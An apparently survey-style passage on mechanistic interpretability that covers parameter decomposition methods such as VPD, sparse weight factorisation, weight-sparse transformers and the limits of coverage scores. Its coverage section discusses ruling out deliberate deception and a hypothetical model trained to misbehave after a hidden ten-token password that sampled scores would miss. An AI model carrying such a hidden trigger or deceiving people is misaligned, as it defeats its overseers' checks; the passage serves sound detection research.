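The 331 million virtual weights in Turner and colleagues' one-layer model connect tokens and features, and the features depend on how the transcoder was trained. Researchers have also started from the weights learned in pretraining, either by splitting an ordinary model's weight matrices into simpler parts or by training models with so few nonzero weights that people can study them one at a time.

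### Parameter decomposition

A model probably doesn't use all of its weights on every input. If part of a matrix reads a direction that is absent from the current activations, it contributes nothing, and deleting it wouldn't change the prediction. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, look for a way to split the weights into parts with four properties:

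- the parts add up to the model's original weights;
- the model needs as few of them as possible on any one input;
- the parts it needs give the right output whichever of the other parts are present;
- each part is as simple as possible.

Several of the same researchers had proposed this approach in 2025. In their earliest version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), each part had a value for every weight in the model, so storing one part took as much memory as the model itself. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) reduced the memory needed by splitting each matrix separately, and trained a second network to predict which parts matter on a given input. The researchers tested both methods mainly on toy models, some with known mechanisms that a decomposition should recover. The 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), comes from the interpretability company Goodfire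 and its collaborators, who applied it to a whole language model.

Parameter decomposition keeps the original architecture, and every combination of parts is a possible setting of the original weights. A transcoder, by contrast, may compute the same output in a different way. Parameter decomposition also works on attention layers, where dictionary methods have struggled.

### How VPD works

VPD writes each weight matrix $W$ as a sum of subcomponents plus a remainder:

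$$W = \Delta + \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

Each subcomponent $u_c v_c^\top$ is a rank-one matrix. It takes the dot product of the incoming activation with $v_c$ and outputs $u_c$ scaled by the result. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for superposition. The remainder $\Delta$ is the part of the matrix that the subcomponents don't reproduce.

A separate network sees the model's activations at all layers and gives each subcomponent a causal importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 at every position in the text. An importance of 1 means that ablating the subcomponent there would change the output. An importance of 0 means that VPD should be able to remove any fraction of it without changing anything. To check these predictions, VPD scales each subcomponent by a mask $m_c$ and runs the model with the new matrix:

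$$W' = m_\Delta \Delta + \sum_c m_c\, u_c v_c^\top, \qquad g_c \le m_c \le 1$$

The remainder always counts as unimportant, so its mask can take any value from 0 to 1. If the importances are right, the KL divergence from the original predictions should be small for every permitted choice of masks.

VPD's test is much stricter than the usual circuit test, which ablates everything outside the circuit at once. The usual test would accept a circuit that omits two subcomponents whose effects cancel, but VPD has to mark both as important because removing only one of them changes the output.

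There are too many combinations of masks to try them all. SPD drew combinations at random, and VPD also searches for the worst ones. The search starts from a permitted setting and repeatedly adjusts the masks in the direction that most increases the KL divergence. With more steps, it can find more damaging combinations.

Training minimises a weighted sum of five terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \beta_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \beta_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{stoch}} + \beta_3 \mathcal{L}_{\text{imp}} + \beta_4 \mathcal{L}_{\text{freq}} + \beta_5 \mathcal{L}_{\Delta}$$

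$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{stoch}}$ are the KL divergences under adversarial and random masks. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{imp}}$ keeps the number of important subcomponents low. It sums $g_c^{\,p}$ over all subcomponents, for some positive power $p$, and averages over positions. $\mathcal{L}_{\Delta}$ keeps the remainder small.

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{freq}}$ is included because two unrelated mechanisms that are never active together can sometimes fit into one rank-one matrix. This term multiplies each $g_c^{\,p}$ by $\log_2(1 + N_c)$, where $N_c$ is the total of $g_c^{\,p}$ for that subcomponent over the batch. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 at 200 positions then adds $200 \log_2 201 \approx 1530$ to the loss, before averaging. Two subcomponents with an importance of 1 at 100 positions each add about 1332 in total, so the term favours splitting, whereas the contribution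 to $\mathcal{L}_{\text{imp}}$ is 200 either way. Even so, some subcomponents in the researchers' decompositions seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, one when the activation pointed along $v_c$ and another when it pointed the opposite way.

### A small model in 10,000 parts

The researchers trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters on a subset of The Pile. They then decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices, but not its embedding and unembedding matrices. The 24 matrices hold about 28 million of the parameters, or 42%.

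| Layer | Subcomponents available | Live | Important at an average position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,728 | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| 1 | 9,728 | 848 | 18.9 |
| 2 | 9,728 | 1,943 | 49.5 |
| 3 | 9,728 | 3,472 | 92.0 |
| Total | 38,912 | 9,972 | 205.0 |

"Live" here means an average importance above one in a million. At a typical position, the model needs about 2% of the live subcomponents.

The full list of subcomponents is no shorter than the original weights. Each subcomponent consists of two vectors with 1,536 to 3,840 numbers in total, depending on the matrix, so the live subcomponents contain between 15 and 38 million numbers. But only 205 subcomponents are in use at one position, and these contain between 0.3 and 0.8 million numbers, or 1–3% of the weights they come from.

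Whether those 205 are enough depends on what happens to the rest. Bushnaq and colleagues ran the decomposed model without the remainder and with several kinds of mask. They reported pretraining compute recovered, which is the share of its training compute that the original model had used when it had the same loss.

| Masks | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
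| Every subcomponent on | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks between $g_c$ and 1 | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each subcomponent scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only those above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The 82.4% measures how well the subcomponents add up to the original weights. All of them are on, so this figure is not evidence that 205 of them explain a prediction. The 26.9% comes from random masks, which leave an unimportant subcomponent at half strength on average, so it includes contributions from subcomponents that the explanation treats as unnecessary. Keeping only the subcomponents that the method marks as important recovers 8.0–11.8%, which is the relevant range for a short explanation.

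The same result looks much better when compared with uniform guessing. Assigning equal probability to all 50,277 tokens in the model's vocabulary would give a loss of 10.83, so a loss of 2.94 preserves 97% of the original model's improvement over that baseline.

The researchers compare their figures with the 10% for OpenAI's GPT-4 dictionary, which replaced activations at a single point, whereas VPD decomposes every layer. They point out that they are assuming both models were trained about equally efficiently. The models also differ enormously in size, so the comparison shows little except that both methods lose a lot on this measure.

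### The search for damaging ablations

The researchers then let the adversary search for longer, on 128 passages of 512 tokens each. It could remove each subcomponent only to the extent that the subcomponent's importance allowed.

| Search steps | KL divergence from the original |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

Setting all the decomposed matrices to zero gives about 67, so after 160 steps, removing only the parts classified as unimportant does more than a third as much damage as deleting every attention and MLP matrix. Even the 0.83 is large compared with the 0.51 that results from shifting a prediction between two tokens from 50% each to 90% and 10%.

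The adversarial test is meant to guarantee that explanations of separate inputs can be combined. Suppose the model needs the subcomponents in set $S_1$ on one text and those in $S_2$ on another. If the subcomponents a text doesn't need make no difference to the output on that text, in any combination, a model containing both sets gives the right output on both texts. Researchers could then merge explanations of single inputs into explanations of larger and larger parts of the training data.

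Without such a guarantee, a decomposition could be a lookup table with a separate part for each text, like a dictionary with a latent for every possible activation. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that a test that varies the supposedly unimportant parts would reject this lookup table, because turning on the parts for other texts would ruin the output.

The researchers don't know how much robustness is enough. Requiring complete robustness could be a mistake, since an adversary can add up many tiny accidental effects from parts of the model that hardly matter, like the interference weights in the one-layer model. They suggest requiring robustness to the ablations people are likely to perform in practice, but think their decomposition should be substantially more robust than it is. Given the current results, we can't be sure that explanations of single inputs will combine correctly.

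### Circuits that are too small

The adversarial test also gives a reason to doubt many small circuits. In "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". The researchers looked for the smallest set of subcomponents that preserves this prediction when all the others are switched off, and found a set of six. These form two routes, one that carries the information that the princess is female forward to "lost" and another that detects a verb and favours pronouns that can follow it.

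With only these six subcomponents on, the probability of "her" rises to 0.895, well above the original. When an adversary chooses which of the others to leave on, the probability falls below 0.0005. The six are enough to produce "her", but the circuit leaves out whatever prevents the rest of the model from predicting something else.

A search for a circuit that also withstands adversarial masks found one with 150 subcomponents. Under adversarial masking, the model gave "her" a probability of only 0.443, so these subcomponents don't account for everything. The corresponding circuit for "The prince lost his crown" had 160 subcomponents, 95 of which were also in the princess circuit at the same positions.

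The prompt "<u,v>" shows how misleading the ordinary test can be. The model predicts the closing bracket with a probability of 0.547. Ablating a group of attention subcomponents in layer 1 of the real model reduces this to 0.015. Ablating the same group in the circuit leaves the probability near 1 when everything outside the circuit is off. With adversarial masks, the probability falls to 0.021, much closer to the real model's result.

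These circuits are still attribution graphs for single prompts, and nobody could compute the model's output from such a graph alone. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore say they haven't yet explained the network's computation, although they have found units that an explanation might use.

### Jobs shared between attention heads

Many of the studies in earlier sections explain one attention head at a time, but VPD suggests that a head may be the wrong unit for explaining some functions. One head in layer 1 of the small model attends mostly to the previous token, and several others in the layer also attend to recent tokens. Most of this behaviour comes from one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent that span the heads. Ablating the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them, while ablating other subcomponents had no distinguishable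 effect.

The same query subcomponent also works with another key subcomponent, which matters on 16% of tokens, to direct attention back to punctuation, brackets and line breaks. An explanation of one head would therefore include parts of both jobs and leave out what the other heads contribute to each.

Another example shows that a subcomponent can be strongly active without being important. A query subcomponent in layer 1 is strongly active on most forms of "to be" and similar verbs, but it usually matters only after words such as "it" or "there", as in "there is a problem". It can affect the output only by changing where a head attends, which requires an earlier token with a matching key, and "she is" normally has no such token. A description based on activations alone would include many places where the subcomponent does nothing useful.

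### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP blocks at once, with either VPD subcomponents or transcoders. For a given number of active units, VPD raised the model's loss less. A subcomponent and a transcoder latent aren't equivalent units, so the researchers also compared the methods by the number of units needed for each MLP output and by total active parameters. VPD did better on all three measures.

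However, VPD was trained to preserve the model's final output and the transcoders to preserve each layer's activations, which puts the transcoders at a disadvantage when the test is the final loss. With matched training objectives, VPD no longer had a consistent lead, though it held up better when tested on an objective other than the training one.

To compare how easy the units are to interpret, the researchers gave a language model several texts on which a unit is active and one on which it isn't, and asked the model to pick the odd one out. VPD scored about as well as transcoders trained in the usual way, but only after the researchers ignored importances below 0.1. That cutoff seems reasonable, since dropping the subcomponents below it hardly changes the loss.

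VPD's clearest advantage over sparse dictionaries is that the number of units to explain depends much less on the size chosen before training. When the researchers trained VPD with half, one, two and four times the original number of available subcomponents, the number active at least once in a million tokens stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000, while the number of live transcoder latents grew roughly in line with dictionary size. A stable total at least makes it meaningful to ask what share of the parts has been explained, although the answer still depends on the cut-off, since the other definition of "live" gives 9,972.

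To test their understanding, the researchers edited one subcomponent that is important almost only on the opening characters of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)". They changed its output so that the model would predict "o" next, turning every emoticon into a surprised face. The edit worked, but an ordinary trained correction to the same matrix achieved the same change with fewer side effects when trained on 947 examples. When trained on ten examples, the correction had fewer side effects than the edit near emoticons but more in the rest of the text. The researchers acknowledge that they chose a behaviour that looked easy to edit.

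### A test by a rival group

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, tried VPD on GPT-2 Small. They replaced one MLP matrix and measured how much the loss rose. VPD needed much longer training than the other methods before it improved, and its loss still levelled off above theirs. They therefore used a variant of VPD, trained to reproduce the matrix's output, in their circuit comparison instead of VPD itself.

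They were comparing VPD with a method of their own, which approximates a matrix as the product of two sparse matrices:

$$W \approx AB$$

Each column of $A$ and the matching row of $B$ form a rank-one part, as in VPD, but each part has few nonzero entries and so connects to only a few inputs and outputs. The method fits these matrices to a small sample of activations and doesn't need a network to predict importance. It reached a low loss after a few thousand tokens, while the trained methods needed roughly a million. On four narrow tasks, including indirect object identification (IOI), its circuits also had fewer connections than those of transcoders and the VPD variant.

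This is a rival's test on a single matrix. VPD is sensitive to its training settings and was originally used on whole models, so the result may reflect the set-up more than the method. Still, it suggests that VPD may need a lot of tuning to work well on a new model.

Errors from the sparse factors accumulate. When Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small with these factors, the loss was 3.90. Training the nonzero entries further on next-token prediction lowered it to 3.44, but also changed the weights being explained, so the final factors may no longer describe what the original GPT-2 Small does.

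### Models trained to have few weights

Researchers can train a model that is easier to interpret instead of taking apart an ordinary one. A team at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), forcing most of the weights to be zero during training so that each neuron had only a few connections. This was meant to leave the model less room to mix unrelated computations.

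To find a circuit, the team wrote a simple task and searched for the smallest set of nodes that could perform it, fixing all the others at their average activation over the pretraining data. The main models were trained on Python, and one task was to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark. This circuit has one neuron that detects double quotes and another that detects single quotes.

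The team's summary describes the circuits as often simple enough to draw on a whiteboard. It also calls them global because the same connections apply to every prompt, whereas an attribution graph covers one sentence. But the search for a circuit starts from hand-crafted tasks, so the circuit's neurons may do other things elsewhere in Python code.

These models also need far more compute to train and run than ordinary models with similar abilities. Yan and colleagues cite a figure of 100 to 1,000 times as much. The OpenAI team thinks it unlikely that anyone will ever pretrain frontier models this way. When Yan and colleagues trained their own weight-sparse model and extracted circuits from it, the circuits for IOI and for Python docstrings failed an important test, because ablating them barely reduced performance on the task and sometimes improved it.

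### A rule for each weight

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim asked whether the individual weights of such models make sense over the whole training distribution. They wanted to be able to write a short piece of code that correctly predicts when a randomly chosen nonzero weight matters. Marin-Llobet described this standard in an update published by Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research.

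Their study, published in July 2026, automates this for two weight-sparse models and two ordinary (dense) ones:

1. Set one weight to zero everywhere, run the model on a large sample of text, and measure the change in its predictions at each position.
2. Take the positions that account for 90% of the total KL divergence and show them to a language model.
3. Have the language model write about 100 candidate rules, each a short Python function that looks at the current token and up to eight tokens on either side.
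4. Reject any rule that never fires or that fires at more than half of all positions.
5. Score the remaining rules, keep the best one, and score it again on text that the language model hasn't seen.

The scoring uses two more runs of the model. One restores the weight only where the rule fires, and the other restores it only where the rule doesn't fire. If these runs have losses of $L_f$ and $L_{\neg f}$, the recovery and the inverse are the loss recovered in each:

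$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_{\text{model}}}{L_{\text{abl}} - L_{\text{model}}}, \qquad \text{inverse} = 1 - \frac{L_{\neg f} - L_{\text{model}}}{L_{\text{abl}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

$$\text{score} = \min(\text{recovery},\; 1 - \text{inverse})$$

A good rule should have a high recovery, because the weight has most of its effect where the rule fires, and a low inverse, because the weight has little effect elsewhere. A weight counts as interpretable if its rule scores at least 0.75.

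For the weight in the Python model that matters at "import" and "from", recovery was 100% and the inverse was 0%. Ablating that weight raises the loss by only 0.00042 nats, but this is large for the study, where effects ranged from about 0.001 nats to below 0.000001.

### What excludes a rule that is too broad

The inverse looks like a safeguard against rules that fire too often, but it adds almost nothing. Let $\delta_p$ be the rise in loss at position $p$ when the weight is ablated. Suppose that effects at separate positions add up, so restoring the weight at $p$ removes $\delta_p$ and changes nothing elsewhere. If $F$ is the set of positions where the rule fires, then

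$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\sum_{p \in F} \delta_p}{\sum_{p} \delta_p}, \qquad \text{inverse} = \frac{\sum_{p \notin F} \delta_p}{\sum_{p} \delta_p} = 1 - \text{recovery}$$

One minus the inverse therefore equals the recovery, and so does the score. A rule that fired everywhere would have a recovery of 100%, an inverse of 0% and a perfect score.

Effects don't have to add up exactly, because attention can carry a change at one position to later ones. But in the published examples they nearly do:

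| Rule fires on | Model | Recovery | Inverse | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "import" or "from" | Sparse, Python | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Certain punctuation marks | Dense, stories | 96% | 10% | 106% |
| Technical delimiters | Dense, Pythia-70m | 79% | 19% | 98% |
| "as" | Sparse, stories | 122% | −22% | 100% |
| "would" or "could" | Sparse, stories | 27% | 73% | 100% |

The recovery of 122% for "as" means that restoring the weight only at "as" gives a lower loss than the intact model has. The weight therefore makes predictions worse, on balance, at the other positions.

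The cap on the firing rate excludes rules that are too broad. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim calculate that a rule firing at random would score about the same as its firing rate. Under a cap of 50%, such a rule could reach a score of 0.75 only by luck.

But the cap still allows broad rules. Suppose a weight matters only on "import" and "from", which make up 1% of the tokens in Python code. A rule that fires on any lowercase word might fire on 40% of tokens, yet it would get the same perfect score as a rule that fires only on those two words, because it includes both. A rule can fire at up to half of all positions and capture as little as 75% of the effect and still pass. At those limits, the weight matters on average only three times as much where the rule fires as where it doesn't.

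The score doesn't favour the narrower of two rules that capture the same effect, so a reader also has to look at each rule's firing rate. In practice, most of the rules the language model wrote are narrow, and many just check whether the current token is on a short list.

### How many weights have a rule

Testing a rule on new text once isn't enough when the effects are this small. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim scored each rule again on ten separate samples. In the sparse models, about 85–90% of the variation between weights' scores reflected real differences between the weights. In Pythia-70m the share was 47%, so about half of the apparent differences came from the choice of sample.

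Their robust rate counts a weight only if its rule passes on held-out text and its score is also clearly above what an uninterpretable weight would get. The version of the study at the machine learning conference ICML, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, reports higher figures, which correspond to passing the held-out check without this further requirement. It gives them as ranges, but the models come in the same order on every measure, so we can match them up:

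| Model | Passes the held-out check | Robust rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python | 35% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, stories | 17% | 9.6% |
| Dense, stories | 9% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70m | 5% | 0.4% |

About half of the passing weights in the sparse models are robust, compared with fewer than one in five in the dense models. According to the July paper's abstract, 12 to 31% of a sparse model's weights have a single short description. Both ends of that range fall between the figures in the two columns, so it must include weights that fail the robust test. The right figures for the share of weights with a dependable rule are 9.6% and 15.0%.

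The two models trained on stories give the fairest comparison, because they have the same architecture and learned from the same text. The sparse model's robust rate is more than six times the dense model's. This is partly because more of the sparse model's weights have a large effect, and rules are easier to find for those weights. But the rules for the dense model's few high-impact weights also held up less well on new text.

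All of these rates depend on the language model that writes the rules. The researchers tried four, and the share of weights that passed varied by up to about 30 percentage points, with higher shares for stronger models. The four transformers ranked in the same order whichever model wrote the rules. The rates are therefore stronger evidence that sparse weights are easier to describe than they are of what share can be described.

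The score also depends on the kind of rule allowed. One weight in the string-closing circuit stops the model from predicting a closing quotation mark too early. The best rule that looked only at the current token scored −0.98, because a quotation mark on its own doesn't show whether it opens or closes a string. Allowing the rule to look back up to eight tokens raised the score to 0.83. A Python function of nearby tokens still can't easily express properties such as "this phrase refers to a person", so some weights may score poorly only because the rules are too simple.

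### What the rates leave out

The percentages are shares of components, here a sample of nonzero MLP weights in small models. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also argue that a zero weight is trivially interpretable, so most parameters in a sparse model have an explanation. That is true, but counting zero weights makes the total almost meaningless. If 99% of a model's weights were zero, explaining 15% of the others would only raise the share explained from 99% to 99.15%.

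The rates don't measure how much of the weights' effect the rules explain, either. Weights with larger effects are more likely to have a rule, so the interpretable 15% could account for much more than 15% of what the weights do. But the study scores each weight with all the others intact. To find out how much the rules explain together, researchers would have to restrict many weights to their rules at once and measure the loss. Errors that are small for one weight could add up, as they did when Yan and colleagues replaced every matrix in GPT-2 Small.

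Reading several weights together can still improve on a description of the neuron they feed. One neuron in the sparse Python model seems simply to detect numbers. It has nine nonzero input weights, and their rules distinguish between numbers with one, two and three digits, among other cases. In the sparse story model, another neuron is most active on verbs of speech, such as "whispered". Of its 86 nonzero input weights, the researchers examined the 20 with the largest effects:

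- six increase the neuron's activity on verbs of speech;
- three reduce it on verbs of thought, such as "believed";
- one reduces it on "would" and "could";
- seven respond to punctuation;
- three respond to specific words or patterns, such as "as".

Some of these rules, including the one for "would" and "could", fall well short of the 0.75 threshold. The other 66 weights had effects too small to measure reliably on that sample. Because all 86 are input weights, the rules describe what makes the neuron more or less active, but not how that activity affects the model's next-token prediction.

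## What a high coverage score shows and does not show

If researchers explained 99% of a language model's behaviour on its training data, far more than any method has yet achieved on a strict measure, they would have nearly the whole explanation of why the model predicts ordinary text well. To rule out a dangerous behaviour, they would still need to know that it isn't in the missing 1% and that the explanation holds on text unlike the sample they studied.

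### The case for listing every feature

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) make the best-known argument for completeness in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They want to be confident that a model will never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive people. Behavioural tests can't establish this because they cover only the inputs somebody thought to try. If researchers could list every feature in the model, they could check each one and make a claim about all of them. They might also find dangers that nobody had thought to look for. Superposition makes this difficult because the features don't line up with the neurons, so researchers can't get the list from the architecture.

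Olah, a co-author, said in a forum discussion that Anthropic wants something stronger than behavioural tests because, in the most pessimistic scenarios for AI safety, simple techniques appear to work and then fail in subtle or abrupt ways. He said a developer's first task is to recognise when it is in such a scenario, and called mechanistic interpretability a high-risk bet that could provide compelling evidence that it is. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, similarly traces many of the risks of generative AI to the models' opacity.

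Ruling out dangerous features requires checking all of a model's features. Sparse dictionaries systematically lack latents for rare concepts, so if one feature in a million is dangerous and that feature is rare, the chance of missing it could be close to 100% even when the dictionary accounts for most of what the model does. If researchers could check a random 99% of the features instead, the chance of missing it would be 1%.

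Inspecting features one at a time would also reveal a danger only if it were visible in a single feature. Individually harmless features could combine to produce a harmful behaviour, just as features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" can jointly identify New York City. The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet has about 12 million working features, which form 72 trillion pairs, too many to check by hand.

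Finally, features have to be the right units for the list. In an update on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that it was not yet persuaded that sparse features were the "fundamental truth" of a model. They might instead be a convenient lens that reveals some features and hides others. Some critics expect that certain features are spread over several layers or form only during a computation, in which case a fixed list would leave them out.

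### Rare behaviours and average scores

Like a rare concept missing from a dictionary, a rare behaviour missing from an explanation is hard to detect in an average. If the behaviour occurs on one token in ten million and the explanation predicts those tokens 10 nats worse than the model does, the omission adds only a millionth of a nat to the average loss. A total gap of 0.1 nats between explanation and model would be 100,000 times as large. The four-layer model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed improves on uniform guessing by 8.12 nats, so even an explanation that preserved 99.9% of this improvement would leave a gap of 0.008 nats, about 8,000 times the contribution of the rare behaviour.

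Researchers also could not detect the omission by measuring the average more precisely. If the explanation's error varies from token to token with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, the random error in the average over $n$ tokens is $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. Reducing this random error to a millionth of a nat takes 250 billion tokens, and researchers still couldn't tell from the average which behaviour was missing.

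Looking at the largest errors works better than averaging. A sample of a billion tokens would contain the behaviour about 100 times, and the explanation would be wrong by 10 nats each time. Anyone who sorted the sample by error and read the worst cases would probably find the behaviour, although harmless oddities such as garbled text might also rank near the top. This takes almost no extra work once the researchers have computed the average, so coverage studies could report the worst cases too.

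A coverage score only reflects behaviours that occur in the sample. Suppose somebody has trained a model to misbehave after a password of ten random tokens. With GPT-2 Small's vocabulary there are about $10^{47}$ such passwords, so a random sample of text almost certainly won't contain the right one. An explanation that left out the password could therefore still have a perfect coverage score on ordinary text.

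An explanation of the weights could in principle reveal such a behaviour without an example, because the model must have some mechanism for recognising the password. But the usual ways of counting components would tend to discard that mechanism. A subcomponent that matters on one token in ten million falls below Bushnaq and colleagues' cut-off for live subcomponents, and the usual test for dead latents can also discard latents that rarely activate.

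An adversarial search, like the one in parameter decomposition, looks for the worst case instead of the average. But that search varies which parts of the model to ablate and keeps the text fixed. Finding the password would require searching over inputs, which is a much larger problem.

### Global accounts and accounts tied to a distribution

Researchers disagree about whether an explanation should refer to the training data at all. Part of the dispute began when *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* claimed that one can tell what a one-layer attention-only transformer does by reading its weights, without running it. According to the paper, the weights amount to a table of skip-trigrams, in which an earlier token and the current token together make some next token more or less likely.

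A later forum post gave a counterexample. A model has to predict the last character of four strings: ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT. Let $s_A$ be the amount that an earlier A adds to the logit of T minus the logit of F, and likewise for the other letters. The current token is always Q, so we can include its constant contribution in $s_A$ and $s_B$. If the contributions simply add up, the four strings require

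$$s_A + s_C > 0, \quad s_B + s_D > 0, \quad s_A + s_D < 0, \quad s_B + s_C < 0$$

Adding the two inequalities on the left gives a positive total for all four letters, but adding the two on the right makes the same total negative, so no table of skip-trigrams can do the task.

Two attention heads can do this together. One attends to B whenever B is present, and then writes nothing. If B is absent, it attends to C or D and writes T for C and F for D. The other head does the same with A in place of B, except that it writes F for C and T for D. This works because a head's attention weights add up to one, so attention to one token takes attention away from the others.

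Understanding what a head's weight for C does therefore requires knowing which other tokens are likely to be present. The post gives a more realistic example, a head that suggests related nouns in news articles. In a Python file, the head might attend to Python keywords and write nothing, which would switch off the noun suggestions. Someone reading the weights one at a time would miss this. The post concludes that researchers should accept that explanations depend on the data.

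Olah welcomed the example but drew a different lesson from it, using an analogy with proteins that compete to bind to the same target. His "global story" is a table of how strongly each protein binds, and his "on distribution story" is a list of which proteins block which others in practice. Suppose three proteins have binding strengths of 10, 3 and 1, and the weakest has only ever occurred together with the strongest. The list then contains only the fact that the strongest blocks the weakest. If a new mixture contains just the two weaker proteins, we can still predict from the table which will block the other, but the list has no entry for that pair.

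He prefers the global account because he cares most about whether models will be safe on inputs unlike their training data. An incomplete global account worries him much less than an account that holds only on a narrow distribution, partly because of his early experience with arithmetic. He would reluctantly accept an account based on the whole training distribution if there were a compelling theoretical argument that it captured everything and would generalise.

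But he also thinks the training data is useful for more than making the analysis easier. A global account of a model includes its accidents, such as the weight in Turner and colleagues' small model that favours "utions" after "IN". A researcher can call that weight a bug only by referring to the training data or to some other task. He thinks a researcher should be able to derive the on-distribution account from a good global account by adding information about which inputs occur together. The global account can't be derived from the on-distribution one, just as binding strengths can't be derived from the list of blocked proteins.

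One reply pointed out that the standard account of induction heads is itself specific to a particular distribution of inputs, because those heads also do an unspecified amount of other work. Another, from a researcher at Redwood Research, noted that explaining a model's strange behaviour on a few inputs will probably require knowing how it behaves on many more. On this view, studying behaviour on a broad distribution helps to explain narrow behaviour, as well as the reverse.

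Coverage scores are averages over a sample of text, so they measure how well an explanation works on the distribution that the sample came from. They can't be used to distinguish the table from the list if the sample doesn't include the new mixture. A global account may even look worse, because much of its length describes cases that never occur in the sample.

There may also be no global account in a form people can use. A mathematician asked in a forum whether all the relevant data could be divided into small regions, each with a valid explanation, without any single explanation holding across all of them. The local explanations would together cover 100% of the inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues' adversarial test is meant to rule this out, but their decomposition isn't yet robust enough to do so.

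### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether an explanation that fits the training distribution also fits other data. They trained transformers on artificial languages of balanced brackets and on code completion, then simplified the models in ways researchers often use to study them, such as keeping only the few directions along which a set of activations varies most. They compared each simplified model with the original, both on text like the training data and on text that differed from it in a controlled way, such as more deeply nested brackets.

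The simplified models matched the originals more closely on familiar data than on unfamiliar data. On unfamiliar data, the simplified model sometimes failed where the original succeeded, and sometimes generalised better than the original. The second outcome is arguably worse for safety, because anyone who studied the simplified model would conclude that the original was more reliable than it is. The circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) similarly outperformed GPT-2 Small on altered prompts.

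A simplification can explain nearly all the variance on the training data and still omit something the model needs on other inputs. Suppose that a model uses one direction in its activations to represent how far a string's nesting goes beyond ten levels. The training strings rarely go that deep, so the activations hardly vary along this direction, and it accounts for only 0.1% of the total variance. A simplification that drops it still explains 99.9% of the variance and barely changes the loss. On strings with 20 levels, however, the model depends on the direction that the simplification removed.

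Sparse dictionaries and parameter decomposition carry the same risk, since their training also minimises errors on a sample. Testing on broad pretraining text reduces this risk compared with testing on templates, because the sample contains more kinds of input. But people also use language models for conversations and tasks that look little like web pages, and a score on The Pile or OpenWebText doesn't measure how well an explanation holds there. A second score on different text would at least show how much worse the explanation does outside the original sample.

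### Several explanations with the same score

Different explanations of the same network can all score perfectly on every possible input. Suppose a small network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 only when exactly one of them is 1. It might check that at least one input is 1 and that not both are. Or it might check whether the left input is 1 and the right is 0, check whether the reverse is true, and output 1 if either check succeeds. Both procedures give the right output for all four combinations of inputs, so only the network's intermediate steps can show which one it uses.

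Looking at the intermediate steps doesn't always settle the matter. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. They followed two common strategies:

- find a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour, then work out what each part of it computes;
- write down an algorithm, then look for activations in the network that correspond to its steps and respond as they should to interventions.

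Neither strategy gave a unique answer. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms matched the network's activations under intervention, and a single algorithm could match several sets of activations.

These were tiny networks computing logical functions, so the number of rival explanations found for them is weak evidence of how many a language model would have. A broad distribution of text should rule out many rivals that a handful of inputs can't. But a language model has far more parts that could be matched to an algorithm, and its explanations score much lower, which leaves more room for them to disagree. Two explanations that each predict the model correctly on 80% of inputs can differ from each other on up to 40%.

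Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that neural networks contain implicit explanations which researchers can extract, and that how faithfully an explanation fits a model is a well-defined question. They also require explanations to be causal and falsifiable. Their position answers the criticism that interpretability is only storytelling, but two explanations can still get the same score on a well-defined measure of fit.

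Whether this matters depends on how the explanations differ. Two dictionaries that divide the same plane into different latents, as in the time-of-day example, describe the same information and should lead to the same predictions. Two algorithms that match on the training data but predict different behaviour on a new input are a more serious problem, because at most one of them can be right. Méloux and colleagues note that people who only want to predict and control a model may not need a unique explanation, but those who think understanding requires one will need stricter criteria.

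Researchers running a coverage study can try to construct another explanation with a similar score. If they find one, they can look for inputs or ablations for which the two explanations make different predictions, and test those. McDougall and colleagues did something similar when they asked whether head 10.7 responds to predicted tokens or only to repeated ones.

### Proofs that hold on every input

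All the scores so far depend on a sample. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained small one-layer transformers with a single attention head to output the largest of several numbers. They then used explanations of how the models work to prove a minimum accuracy over all possible inputs, rather than a sample.

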